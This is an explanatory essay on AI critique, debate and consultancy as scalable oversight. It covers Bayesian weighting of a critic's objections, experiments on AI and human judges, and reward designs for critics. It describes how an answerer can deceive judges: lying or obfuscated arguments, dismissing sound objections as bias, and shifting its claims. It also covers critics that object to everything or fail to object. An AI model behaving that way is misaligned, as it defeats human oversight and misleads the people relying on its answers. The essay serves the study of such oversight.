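# Designing AI critique and debate so that objections can count against an answer

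## What AI critique and debate are, and when an objection should change a verdict

AI critique and AI debate are ways of supervising an AI system whose work is too hard or too long for the supervisor to check alone. One system, the *answerer*, gives an answer. Another, the *critic*, examines it and may object. A *judge*, either a human or a weaker AI model, then decides whether the answer stands. Developers can act on the verdict directly or use it as a reward in training, so that the answerer learns to give answers the judge accepts. Researchers class both methods as *scalable oversight*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the aim as evaluating and steering a more capable system with substantially fewer resources, and adds that the method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

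Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example of the difficulty. An AI agent carries out a quantitative social science project and hands over a paper and a codebase. Suppose the agent computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and wrote up the most surprising one. Every number in the paper may be correct and the conclusion still worthless, and even an expert reading the paper could easily miss the problem. A critic that has read the code could point to the loop that ran the comparisons.

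Whether pointing out a flaw is enough depends on how hard the task is. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced AI debate, ranks tasks by how much help a supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice until somebody points it out. On the hardest, the claim that there is a flaw may itself be hard to assess and may have flaws of its own, so a single round of criticism is not enough and two systems need to argue over the answer.

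### Critique, debate and consultancy

In single critique, the critic comments once and nobody replies. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reads a question and an answer (mostly computer code) and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer.

In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge. Protocols differ in who picks the sides. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, mostly assigned each debater an answer to defend, whether or not it would have given that answer itself. They also ran an "open" version, in which one debater defended its own answer and its opponent had to defend the other one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further by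 letting the critic agree with the answerer. How the sides are chosen determines how much a judge can learn from the mere fact that the critic objected.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions, but nobody opposes it. In the standard version, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In *open consultancy*, the consultant picks its own answer, so it is no longer assigned a wrong one, and the main remaining difference from debate is the lack of a critic.

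### The bet behind debate

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction as simple as "whoever said the most useful true thing", and one side's win is the other's loss.

Their example is a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February. The full case for one destination over the other is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees a single path through it, on which each side had every reason to go for the weakest spot in the other's case.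 One flaw is enough: a debater who knocks out one of the opponent's claims does not have to answer the rest. (Where a case rests on several weak pieces of evidence together, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if its owner overstated it.)

All of this rests on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, one can hope that two well-trained debaters will both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since any lie would lose them the game. The original proposal also told judges to vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which relaxed that rule, explains that if lies are easier to refute than truths when both sides play as well as possible, the rule implies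 that the best debaters never lie. If lies are not easier to refute, the rule looks much less attractive, because a debater can win by convincing the judge that an honest opponent lied.

Irving and colleagues say that whether the premise holds is an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting. Their mathematical support is an analogy with complexity theory. A judge who can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks on proposed solutions can decide questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same kind of judge could decide any question in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. This result may not carry over to practice, because real debaters make mistakes and human judges are not algorithms.

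"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They then took turns revealing single pixels, six in total. The judge, an image classifier that saw only the revealed pixels, chose whichever of the two digits fitted them better. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. This was despite the experimenters trying all nine possible lies on each image and counting a win for the liar if any of them worked. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time and the honest debater won 85.2%. These results depended largely on making the liar commit to a digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time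 with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

This setting favors honesty, because debaters cannot lie about a pixel. Some lies still succeeded. They clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 passed for an 8 particularly often. An honest debater could have refuted "it is an 8" by uncovering a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules let debaters uncover only bright pixels.

In natural language the premise can fail in at least two places. First, the critic may be unable to find the flaw. Li and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments that an opponent cannot efficiently refute, as the major obstacle in theoretical work on debate. Second, the critic may find the flaw but the judge may not recognize it as one. Irving and colleagues already worried that people might rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution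 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the possibility that a human cannot tell truth from a sophisticated lie when both are too complex for the human to follow. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call the results of earlier experiments mixed. Even if the premise held, a debater could reach a correct verdict by honest means and still choose which true things to mention, and in what order, for its own purposes, as Holland and colleagues point out.

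### When an objection counts

An objection *counts* if the verdict depends on whether the objection is sound. A judge who dismisses every objection because objecting is the critic's job will give the same verdict whether the critic has found a fatal error or invented one. So will a judge who believes every objection.

Dismissing a critic can nevertheless be correct. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, shows when. In its odds form it reads:

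$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{answer wrong})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{answer right})}$$

The last fraction is the weight of the objection. It compares how often this critic objects to wrong answers with how often it objects to right ones. It does not include how often the critic objects overall or how confident the critic sounds.

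Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, so the odds that it is wrong are 3 to 7. An indiscriminate critic objects to 95% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. Its objection has a weight of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the judge should still give the answer a 69% chance of being right. A selective critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. Its objection has a weight of 5.3, which lowers the chance that the answer is right to about 30%. Although the indiscriminate critic catches more errors, hearing only "I object" from it gives the judge almost no reason to change the verdict.

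The indiscriminate critic is more informative when it doesn't object than when it does. It passes 10% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones, so a pass raises the probability that the answer is right from 70% to 82%.

The weight an objection needs also depends on how often the answerer is right. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, the judge should reject an answer once it is more likely wrong than right. For an answer that starts with a 70% chance of being right, that takes an objection with a weight above 7/3, which the selective critic's objection easily exceeds. For an answerer that is right 95% of the time, it takes a weight above 19. The same critic's objection would still leave that answer with a 78% chance of being right, so the judge should not reject it just because the critic objected. Overturning a better answerer's answers therefore takes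 either a better critic or objections that give the judge more evidence than the fact that the critic objected.

Experimenters can measure both halves of the ratio. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether AI models notice defects in the material they receive. It reports recall (the share of flawed inputs that a model flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of valid inputs that it flags). Recall divided by the false-alarm rate is the weight of that model's bare complaint. Models with higher recall can also raise more false alarms, so a developer who aims only for higher recall may add little or no weight to a model's complaints.

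In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific preprints and asked AI reviewers to referee them. Given the same one-sentence prompt on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, but that figure can't be used as the bottom half of the ratio, because it is the share of a reviewer's complaints about the unaltered papers that were false. A reviewer that raised one true quibble about every sound paper would have a false-positive rate of zero, yet a judge would learn almost nothing about which papers were sound from the fact that it had complained.

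How much an objection should count also depends on which critic raised it, so a judge can't weigh it knowing only that a critic objected. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI auditors checked the same 300 solutions for correct answers that bypassed the reasoning being tested. The auditors built on Gemini and Claude flagged 26.4% and 25.8% of the solutions. The one built on GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% because, according to the paper, it treated rules meant to tighten the audit as permission to flag more.

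All these figures concern only the fact that a critic objected. A critic assigned to argue against the answer objects whether the answer is right or wrong, so its objection alone has a weight of exactly 1 and should not change the verdict. Debates with assigned positions can still be useful because the judge also sees what the objection contains. Suppose the answer is a computer program, and the critic has to supply an input on which it fails, which the judge then runs. The evidence is now the failed run, so the judge doesn't need to trust the critic. To use invented numbers, if the critic can produce a failed run for 60% of wrong programs, and the test wrongly fails 2% of right ones, the weight is 30, and a program that started with a 70% chance of being right falls to about 7%.

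*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes this to its limit in a protocol similar to consultancy. Acceptance depends only on passing checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through, so persuasion helps the consultant much less.

### Two ways to be wrong

Dismissing sound objections produces *false acceptances*, verdicts that let wrong answers stand, and believing unsound ones produces *false rejections*, verdicts that throw out right answers. McAleese and colleagues found this tension in a single critic, whose longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain invented bugs. These could lead a human into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

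Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, combines two errors: accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. This makes it badly misleading when a protocol makes judges more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and a judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, giving 740 correct verdicts. A persuasive consultant then raises both acceptance rates by 15 points. The gap between the rates is still 40 points, so the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet the number of correct verdicts rises to 800, even as the number of wrong answers accepted rises from 120 to 165. If only 300 of the answers had been right, the same change in the judge would have cut accuracy from 66% to 60%.

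Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, AI judges were as convinced by a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as by one that had chosen the right answer. A more knowledgeable consultant will raise such a judge's accuracy without making the judge better at catching errors. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate did slightly worse when the debater had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one.

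Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the verdicts on right answers and on wrong answers separately and averages the two. A judge who accepts everything scores very badly on the wrong answers. Macro-F1 doesn't fully solve the problem, because it still rises from 0.70 to 0.72 in the invented example with 700 right answers. The error rates are more informative. With AI judges on programming problems and grid puzzles, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections stayed roughly flat.

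Which error a critic mostly prevents also depends on whether the judge tends to accept or reject too many answers. Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of showing the judge only the critic's opening stance in addition to the answer. For a Qwen judge that tended to accept too much, this lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 35.0 percentage points and raised it for right answers by 1.8. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject good answers that it could not have produced itself. Seeing the stance raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 points for right answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues regard false acceptance as the worse error in training because it rewards the answerer for flawed reasoning, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward. Someone who uses the verdict to decide whether to release a finished program may well weigh the two errors differently.

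## How objections come to be dismissed as bias

A judge can let a wrong answer stand even after the critic has found the error. This can happen when the answerer replies that objecting is the critic's job and the judge dismisses the objection for that reason. The reply may well be true, but whether it justifies ignoring the objection depends on how much of the objection the judge has to take on trust from the critic.

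### Testimony and argument

Suppose an answerer claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic who says only "that's false" has given testimony. The judge can't see what the critic saw, so the judge can rely on the statement only as far as the critic is competent and honest. If the critic would have said the same about a true claim, the statement is not evidence at all. A critic who says "try n = 40" has given an argument, because the judge can check that the formula yields 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That calculation shows the claim is false even if the critic cared only about winning.

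Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*, and Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* lists fallacious personal attacks as a form of it. But the philosopher Douglas Walton thought that some personal attacks are not fallacies. In one example from Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), a parent tells a child not to smoke because smoking causes chronic disease, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child can reasonably question the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to conclude that the argument is worthless, because a smoker's diseased lungs are evidence no matter who points to them. Walton suggests asking whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the attack is meant to lower that credibility or to prove the conclusion false. If a critic says only "that's false", it is fair to reply that objecting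 is the critic's job, but that reply doesn't answer an objection that can be checked without trusting the critic, such as that a study had a sample size of 40.

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, examine charges of bias. Wilma argues that reports on acid rain exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider this a useful contribution, especially if Wilma had not disclosed her board seat, but they think listeners easily overrate it and treat it as decisive. Had Wilma argued that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could have called her a hypocrite for working for a polluter, so she would be discredited whichever side she took. They propose that the charge should put a burden on Wilma that she can meet, for example by citing an independent agency's investigation. They rule out using the charge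 to end the discussion. In the extreme version, "poisoning the well", the critic claims that nothing a person says can ever be trusted. Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, analyses this as a tactic for silencing an opponent.

An AI critic can easily end up in Wilma's position. Suppose it runs on the same model as the answerer. The judge can dismiss its objections because objecting is its job, and dismiss its approval because it may be going easy on a copy of itself. Both are sensible worries about the critic's testimony. Like Wilma, the critic can get around them by pointing to something the judge can examine without trusting the critic.

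Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects that Walton never systematically designed his patterns of argument to lead to true beliefs, and that many of them are fallacious by that standard. The objection has some force here, because knowing that a charge of bias shifts the burden of proof doesn't tell a judge how far to discount the critic. When the critic's objection is treated as testimony, the judge can decide this from how much more often the critic objects to wrong answers than to right ones.

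Many objections are part testimony and part argument. A critic might quote a sentence from a report and add that nothing elsewhere in the report qualifies it. The judge can look up the quotation in seconds, but has to either take the second claim on trust or read the whole report. The critic's motive is a reason to doubt only what the judge takes on trust.

Motive also matters when the critic has selected its evidence. A critic that finds five inputs on which a program fails has refuted the claim that the program never fails, however hard it searched for them. But the five failures are poor evidence that the program fails often, because a critic that tried a million inputs could find that many in an excellent program.

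The answerer is also an interested party, because it is rewarded when the judge accepts the answer. A judge who dismissed everything an interested party said would have to dismiss the answer as well as the objection.

### Defences that turn objections into support

Some defenses go further and count the objection in the answer's favor. *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes this in conspiracy theories. If an eyewitness contradicts the theory, believers say someone bribed the eyewitness. If a newspaper investigates and finds no plot, they say the newspaper is part of the plot. They can always rescue the theory by adding more conspirators or making them cleverer.

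The philosopher Karl Popper thought people could protect any theory in this way, writing that "every theory can be 'immunized'" against criticism (quoted in Ondráček, 2021, lecture slides on pseudoscience). He credited the term to Hans Albert. If we allow every immunization, no theory is falsifiable, so we have to exclude at least some. Popper was arguing partly against conventionalists, who held that the laws of nature are our own free creations. He thought the only way to avoid their position was to decide not to use their methods. In a debate between AI systems, the people who write the rules can make that decision for everyone before the answerer has anything to defend.

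Boudry and Braeckman's *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011) distinguishes arguments that a believer brings in from outside to defend a belief from defenses that are part of the belief itself. The reply "the critic has to object" is normally brought in from outside. An answer to a question about prime numbers, for example, contains nothing about critics. A conspiracy theory has a built-in defense because it already predicts that powerful people will deny it. If an AI system were asked, for example, whether a rival system was trying to discredit it, its answer could have the same kind of defense.

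Boudry and Braeckman also describe how a skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of a theory, then accuses critics of misrepresenting it. Nicholas Shackel named this the "motte and bailey", after a castle whose owner enjoys the open land in peacetime and retreats to the tower under attack. An answerer might claim that a program handles any input. When the critic produces an input that crashes the program, the answerer says that it obviously meant any *valid* input, and that only a hostile reader would have thought otherwise.

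The rules of probability show what is wrong with counting every objection as support. Before the critic speaks, the judge's probability that the answer is right has to equal the average of what it will be after an objection and after silence, weighted by how likely each is:

$$P(\text{right})=P(\text{objection})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})+P(\text{silence})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{silence})$$

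Suppose the judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct and expects this critic to object nine times out of ten. If an objection raises that probability to 75%, silence has to lower it to 25%. An answerer that treats objections as evidence for its answer must therefore treat silence as strong evidence against it, and it is hard to imagine one doing so. Ignoring the critic is at least consistent, because the probability stays at 70% whether or not the critic objects.

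### Saying beforehand what would count against the answer

One possible test is whether the answerer can state, before the critic speaks, what would show that its answer is wrong. This *failure condition* should describe something the judge could look for, and it should concern the subject of the answer, not who raises the objection. The timing matters because an answerer that has already heard the objection can adjust its claim to avoid it.

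In an invented example, an answerer reads a forty-page lease and tells the tenant they can leave at any time with two months' notice. The critic objects that clause 14 forbids giving notice in the first year.

Without a failure condition, the answerer replies that the critic is rewarded for finding faults and would have objected to some clause whatever the lease said. It adds that the critic had forty pages to search and found only one clause to complain about, so the answer must be sound. When the critic insists that clause 14 settles the matter, the answerer replies that critics always insist. It would dismiss a second clause the same way. The argument is now about the critic, and the judge has no reason to open the lease.

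Now suppose the rules required a failure condition, and the answerer wrote: "This is wrong if any clause limits when the tenant can give notice, or requires more than two months." The critic cites clause 14. The judge finds the clause in the lease and rejects the answer under the condition the answerer set. The answerer could still reply that clause 14 applies only to tenants who took a rent-free first month, but the judge can check that against the lease too. If the critic had instead cited clause 9, which says that notice must be in writing, the judge could have dismissed the objection immediately, without anyone bringing up the critic's motives, because clause 9 doesn't affect when the tenant can give notice or how long it has to be.

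Answerers can abuse this as well. An answerer can protect its answer by choosing a condition that nobody could ever meet ("this is wrong if the lease contains no clause about notice"), so the critic needs to be able to object to the condition itself. An answer can also be wrong in a way the answerer didn't think of, so an unmet condition doesn't show that the answer is right. And for some answers, no single condition would show that they are wrong. A dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, for example, so the answerer can at most say which evidence would lower the 70%, and by roughly how much.

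### Judges who already trust the answerer

A judge can also discount criticism because the answerer is usually right, even if nobody mentions bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with people in this position. They told participants that an AI model was usually but not always right, and in both studies it was right on 75% of the questions. Each question had two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, so few participants could have answered them from their own knowledge.

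In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then revised their probabilities. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments written by an AI model, one for each answer. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% if they had just copied the answer GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly.

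Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. It did make people less trusting. The odds they gave the model's own answer roughly tripled over the conversation, compared with a fivefold increase for people who hadn't seen the arguments. Those who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although this analysis was exploratory.

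The arguments also made readers' probabilities worse overall. Their Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) was 0.376, against 0.329 for people who did not read the arguments. Recchia and colleagues explain that the second group mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, which gives a good score when the model is right three times out of four.

They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Looking for contradictions won't help much against a model that is consistently wrong or one that lies competently.

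The second study gave people more time and better tools. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six extra questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer. These made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the extra questions did slightly worse. In a second wave of 39, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer, the two groups did about equally well.

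More worryingly, the research left participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In the shorter conference version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), one participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Someone who searches for problems and finds none should usually become more confident, and will sometimes be wrong through bad luck, so growing more confident in a wrong answer isn't necessarily bias. But if a person weighs evidence correctly, their log odds on wrong answers should fall or stay the same when averaged over many such answers. Participants' log odds rose, so they were probably giving too much weight to a search that had found nothing. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve questions, and these may have been unusually hard to research.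 Domain experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions for those twelve were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. As a group they scored 73%, the same as the 106 participants in the main study, and two of them scored higher than anyone in that study. Ten people are too few to conclude much from, but there is no sign that seeing GPT-4's answer helped.

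Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more optimistic result. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could talk to an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. The reanalysis covers 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people were answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy can beat both the person and the model with almost no checking, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

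I expect harder questions to lead to longer conversations anyway, so the message counts alone don't show that cross-examination was useless. The pattern also didn't hold in the experiment's other test, which used long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Conversation length made no significant difference there.

Neither of Recchia and colleagues' studies included a critic that argued with the model over several turns, and both used models from 2023. The researchers say their results reveal little about stronger methods. But the studies do show how a judge can still trust the answerer after 20 minutes of honest checking, which is more attention than many objections will get.

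### The same text under a different name

Experimenters can test whether judges are reacting to an objection or to whoever made it by keeping the text the same and changing the name on it. Germani and Spitale (2025) did this in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, using statements on politics and public health. Four AI models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with different sources, such as "a person", "a person from China" or one of the four models, giving 192,000 ratings in total.

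When no source was given, the models' average agreement with each other's statements was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international politics, the same label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped by only 2.6 points, and Mistral's drop of 4.5 wasn't statistically significant.

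One case closely resembles the dismissal of a critic. DeepSeek gave the same statement in favor of Taiwanese independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person could be expected to support the One-China principle.

Three of the four models agreed less with statements when told that they had written them. So we can't assume that an AI judge will favor an answer labeled as its own.

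These were opinions, which a judge can't check as it can a counterexample, and none of the labels said that the speaker had been told to object. The models are also old now. A more direct test would give judges the same objections, some sound and some not, labelled as coming from either an assigned critic or a neutral reviewer. If judges behaved well, the label would affect how they treated a bare assertion like "this is wrong" but not how they treated a counterexample like n = 40.

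Germani and Spitale ran no experiment on people, but they cite extensive psychological research in which the apparent source of a message changes how people judge it. Teaching judges about the genetic fallacy may not be enough to prevent this. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to someone who recognizes that it is irrelevant.

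A press release about the study, published by the German science news service idw, recommends asking a model the same question with and without the source to see whether the result changes. In a debate, the judge could assess the checkable parts of an objection before learning who raised it. The judge should still learn the source eventually, because it needs the critic's track record to decide how much to trust the critic's unsupported claims.

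### When judges aren't allowed to dismiss

If judges learn that they must never dismiss an objection as bias, some will overcorrect and uphold objections because they can't think of an answer, or because upholding them feels fair.

The second study by Recchia and colleagues contains a mild version of this. Some participants received suggested research questions meant to help them find errors. They trusted wrong answers just as much as participants who didn't receive the questions, and trusted right answers less.

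With a good answerer, small mistakes of this kind add up quickly. Suppose a critic objects to all of 100 answers, 75 of which are right, and the judge upholds 80% of the objections to wrong answers and a third of the objections to right ones. The judge rejects 20 wrong answers but also 25 right ones, for a total of 70 correct verdicts. A judge who ignored the critic would have got 75. The critic still reduces the number of wrong answers accepted from 25 to 5, which may be well worth it for a bridge design but probably isn't for most everyday questions.

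A rule against dismissal should therefore prohibit only responding to a point the judge can check by attacking the critic's motives instead of addressing the point. It shouldn't make objections any harder to reject on their merits. If the judge opens the lease and finds that clause 14 is about parking, the objection fails.

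## What the critic is told and rewarded to do

A judge has much less reason to suspect a critic of bias if the critic was free to approve the answer and had nothing to lose by approving it. Developers set these conditions when they choose the critic's brief, meaning the instruction about what it must argue, and its reward in training.

### Three possible briefs

The simplest instruction for a critic is to oppose every answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a critic like this at OpenAI. It read summaries and had to name a flaw in each one, even if the summary was perfect. Because it objects whether or not a summary is flawed, the bare fact that it objects has a weight of 1. To get around this, they trained the same model to give two scores as well, one estimating the chance that the answer had any flaw and the other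 the chance that a particular criticism was valid and helpful. Unlike the bare objection, these scores can give a judge evidence about whether the answer is flawed.

A critic whose position is assigned at random may have to attack the answer or defend it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI experts with access to a science-fiction story each argued for an assigned answer to a question about it, before judges who couldn't see the story. When positions are assigned this way, bare approval has a weight of 1, as a bare objection does. In the "open" debates of Kenton and colleagues, the judge could learn something from the first debater's choice of answer, but not from the mere fact that its opponent disagreed, since the opponent had to.

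An objection can be evidence by itself only if the critic is free to agree or disagree, like the one Elasky and colleagues used. Such a critic's approval can also be evidence.

Requiring a critic to object still has some value, because it at least makes the critic look for the answer's weakest point instead of agreeing after a quick glance. If a competent critic searches a lease and the worst it can find is that notice must be in writing, the answer is probably fine. But the judge has to be able to tell a weak objection from a strong one, and that is hard on the questions where people want an AI critic's help.

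### Letting the system choose its side

Forced positions also distort comparisons between debate and consultancy. Say a judge accepts right answers with probability $a$ after hearing a consultant argue for them, and wrong answers with probability $b$. If the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is:

$$\tfrac12\,a+\tfrac12\,(1-b)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(a-b)$$

If a consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, a judge who accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones is correct 60% of the time. If the consultant instead picks its own answer and is right 85% of the time, the same judge, with the same acceptance rates, is correct 74% of the time (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4). A debate protocol that scored 70% would look better than consultancy in the first setup and worse in the second.

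Quanta Magazine reports that in the experiments with science-fiction stories, AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% without it. If the 54% comes from consultants who argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges were bad at telling a true case from a false one, accepting right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But the figure doesn't measure how well they would have done with a consultant free to give its own best answer.

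Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should use this freer version as their baseline, and that it can work even if the consultant would like to deceive people. The developer asks the system to pick an answer and justify it, shows both to the judge, and rewards the system according to how likely the judge thinks it is that the answer is right. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, the system earns most by picking the true one, whatever it would prefer people to believe. After training, the developer just takes the answer the system picks. (Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, left the final verdict to the judge.)

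Roger thought that a consultant that chooses which side to argue could sometimes beat debate. Suppose the judge's reactions are mostly noise, with true answers only slightly more convincing on average. A debate then picks the right answer only slightly more than half the time. A consultant that can't predict the noise does best by arguing for the side that is more convincing on average, which is always the right answer. The calculation assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge also sees the opposing argument, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic.

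Akbir Khan, who works on debate, objected that there is no particular reason for true answers to be more convincing in consultancy, where nobody is there to expose a false argument. Khan could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In debate, the judge sees both cases and has to choose. When the false answer is more convincing, open consultancy does worse than consultancy with assigned answers, because the consultant will pick the false answer every time instead of half the time. Roger replied that nobody yet knew when the interaction between arguments starts to matter, and that experiments would have to settle it.

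Another researcher, who had run comparisons with assigned answers, defended the practice for a different reason. If a model is right 90% of the time and may choose its answer, a judge can score 90% by always deferring to it. Assigning answers so that the judge starts from even odds makes it easier to see how much the judge learned from the exchange. That is a good reason to assign answers in an experiment that measures a judge, but not when somebody needs the right answer. The researcher agreed that nobody would want to assign answers in practice.

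Letting the system choose which side to argue creates a problem in training, though. If it usually chooses well, the judge can learn to trust the choice and stop reading the justification. Every choice then gets the full reward, so training no longer corrects the system's choices. Roger's solution is to have the judge score each case as if the side had been drawn at random. A judge who trains a critic that may agree or disagree could do the same, and take the critic's choice into account only after training.

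### Paying for objections

Instructions that let the critic agree with an answer achieve nothing if the critic gets more reward for objecting. Suppose the developer gives the critic a reward of 1 when the judge rejects the answer and 0 otherwise, and the judge accepts any answer that nobody objects to. The critic then gets 0 for staying silent, but its expected reward for objecting is above 0 if there is any chance that the objection will persuade the judge, so its best policy is to object to every answer.

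Now suppose the critic gains 1 if the judge upholds its objection, loses 3 if the judge throws the objection out, and gets 0 for letting the answer pass. If $p$ is the probability that the judge upholds the objection, the critic can expect to earn

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 3=4p-3$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 3/4. With a gain of $G$ and a loss of $L$, the threshold is $L/(G+L)$, so a developer can make the critic as cautious as they like by raising the loss.

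If the judge never makes mistakes, $p$ is the probability that the objection is sound, so the critic objects only when it is more than 75% sure of having found a real error. As the answerer improves, a well-calibrated critic under this payoff needs stronger evidence before it objects. To be 75% sure that a given answer is wrong, it needs evidence with a weight of 7 if 30% of the answers are wrong, and a weight of 57 if only 5% are wrong.

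Real judges do make mistakes, and the critic's reward depends on the verdict. Let $q$ be the critic's probability that its objection is sound, $u$ the share of sound objections that the judge upholds, and $v$ the share of unsound ones. Then:

$$p=qu+(1-q)v$$

A judge who upholds 90% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones does little damage. The critic just has to be a bit surer before it objects, with $q$ above about 81%. But if the judge upholds 90% of sound objections and 80% of unsound ones, $p$ is at least 0.8 whatever the critic has found, so the critic objects to everything despite the penalty of 3. A judge who is too hard to convince causes the opposite problem. If the judge upholds 70% of sound objections and fewer unsound ones, $p$ never reaches 3/4, so the critic doesn't object even to errors it is certain of.

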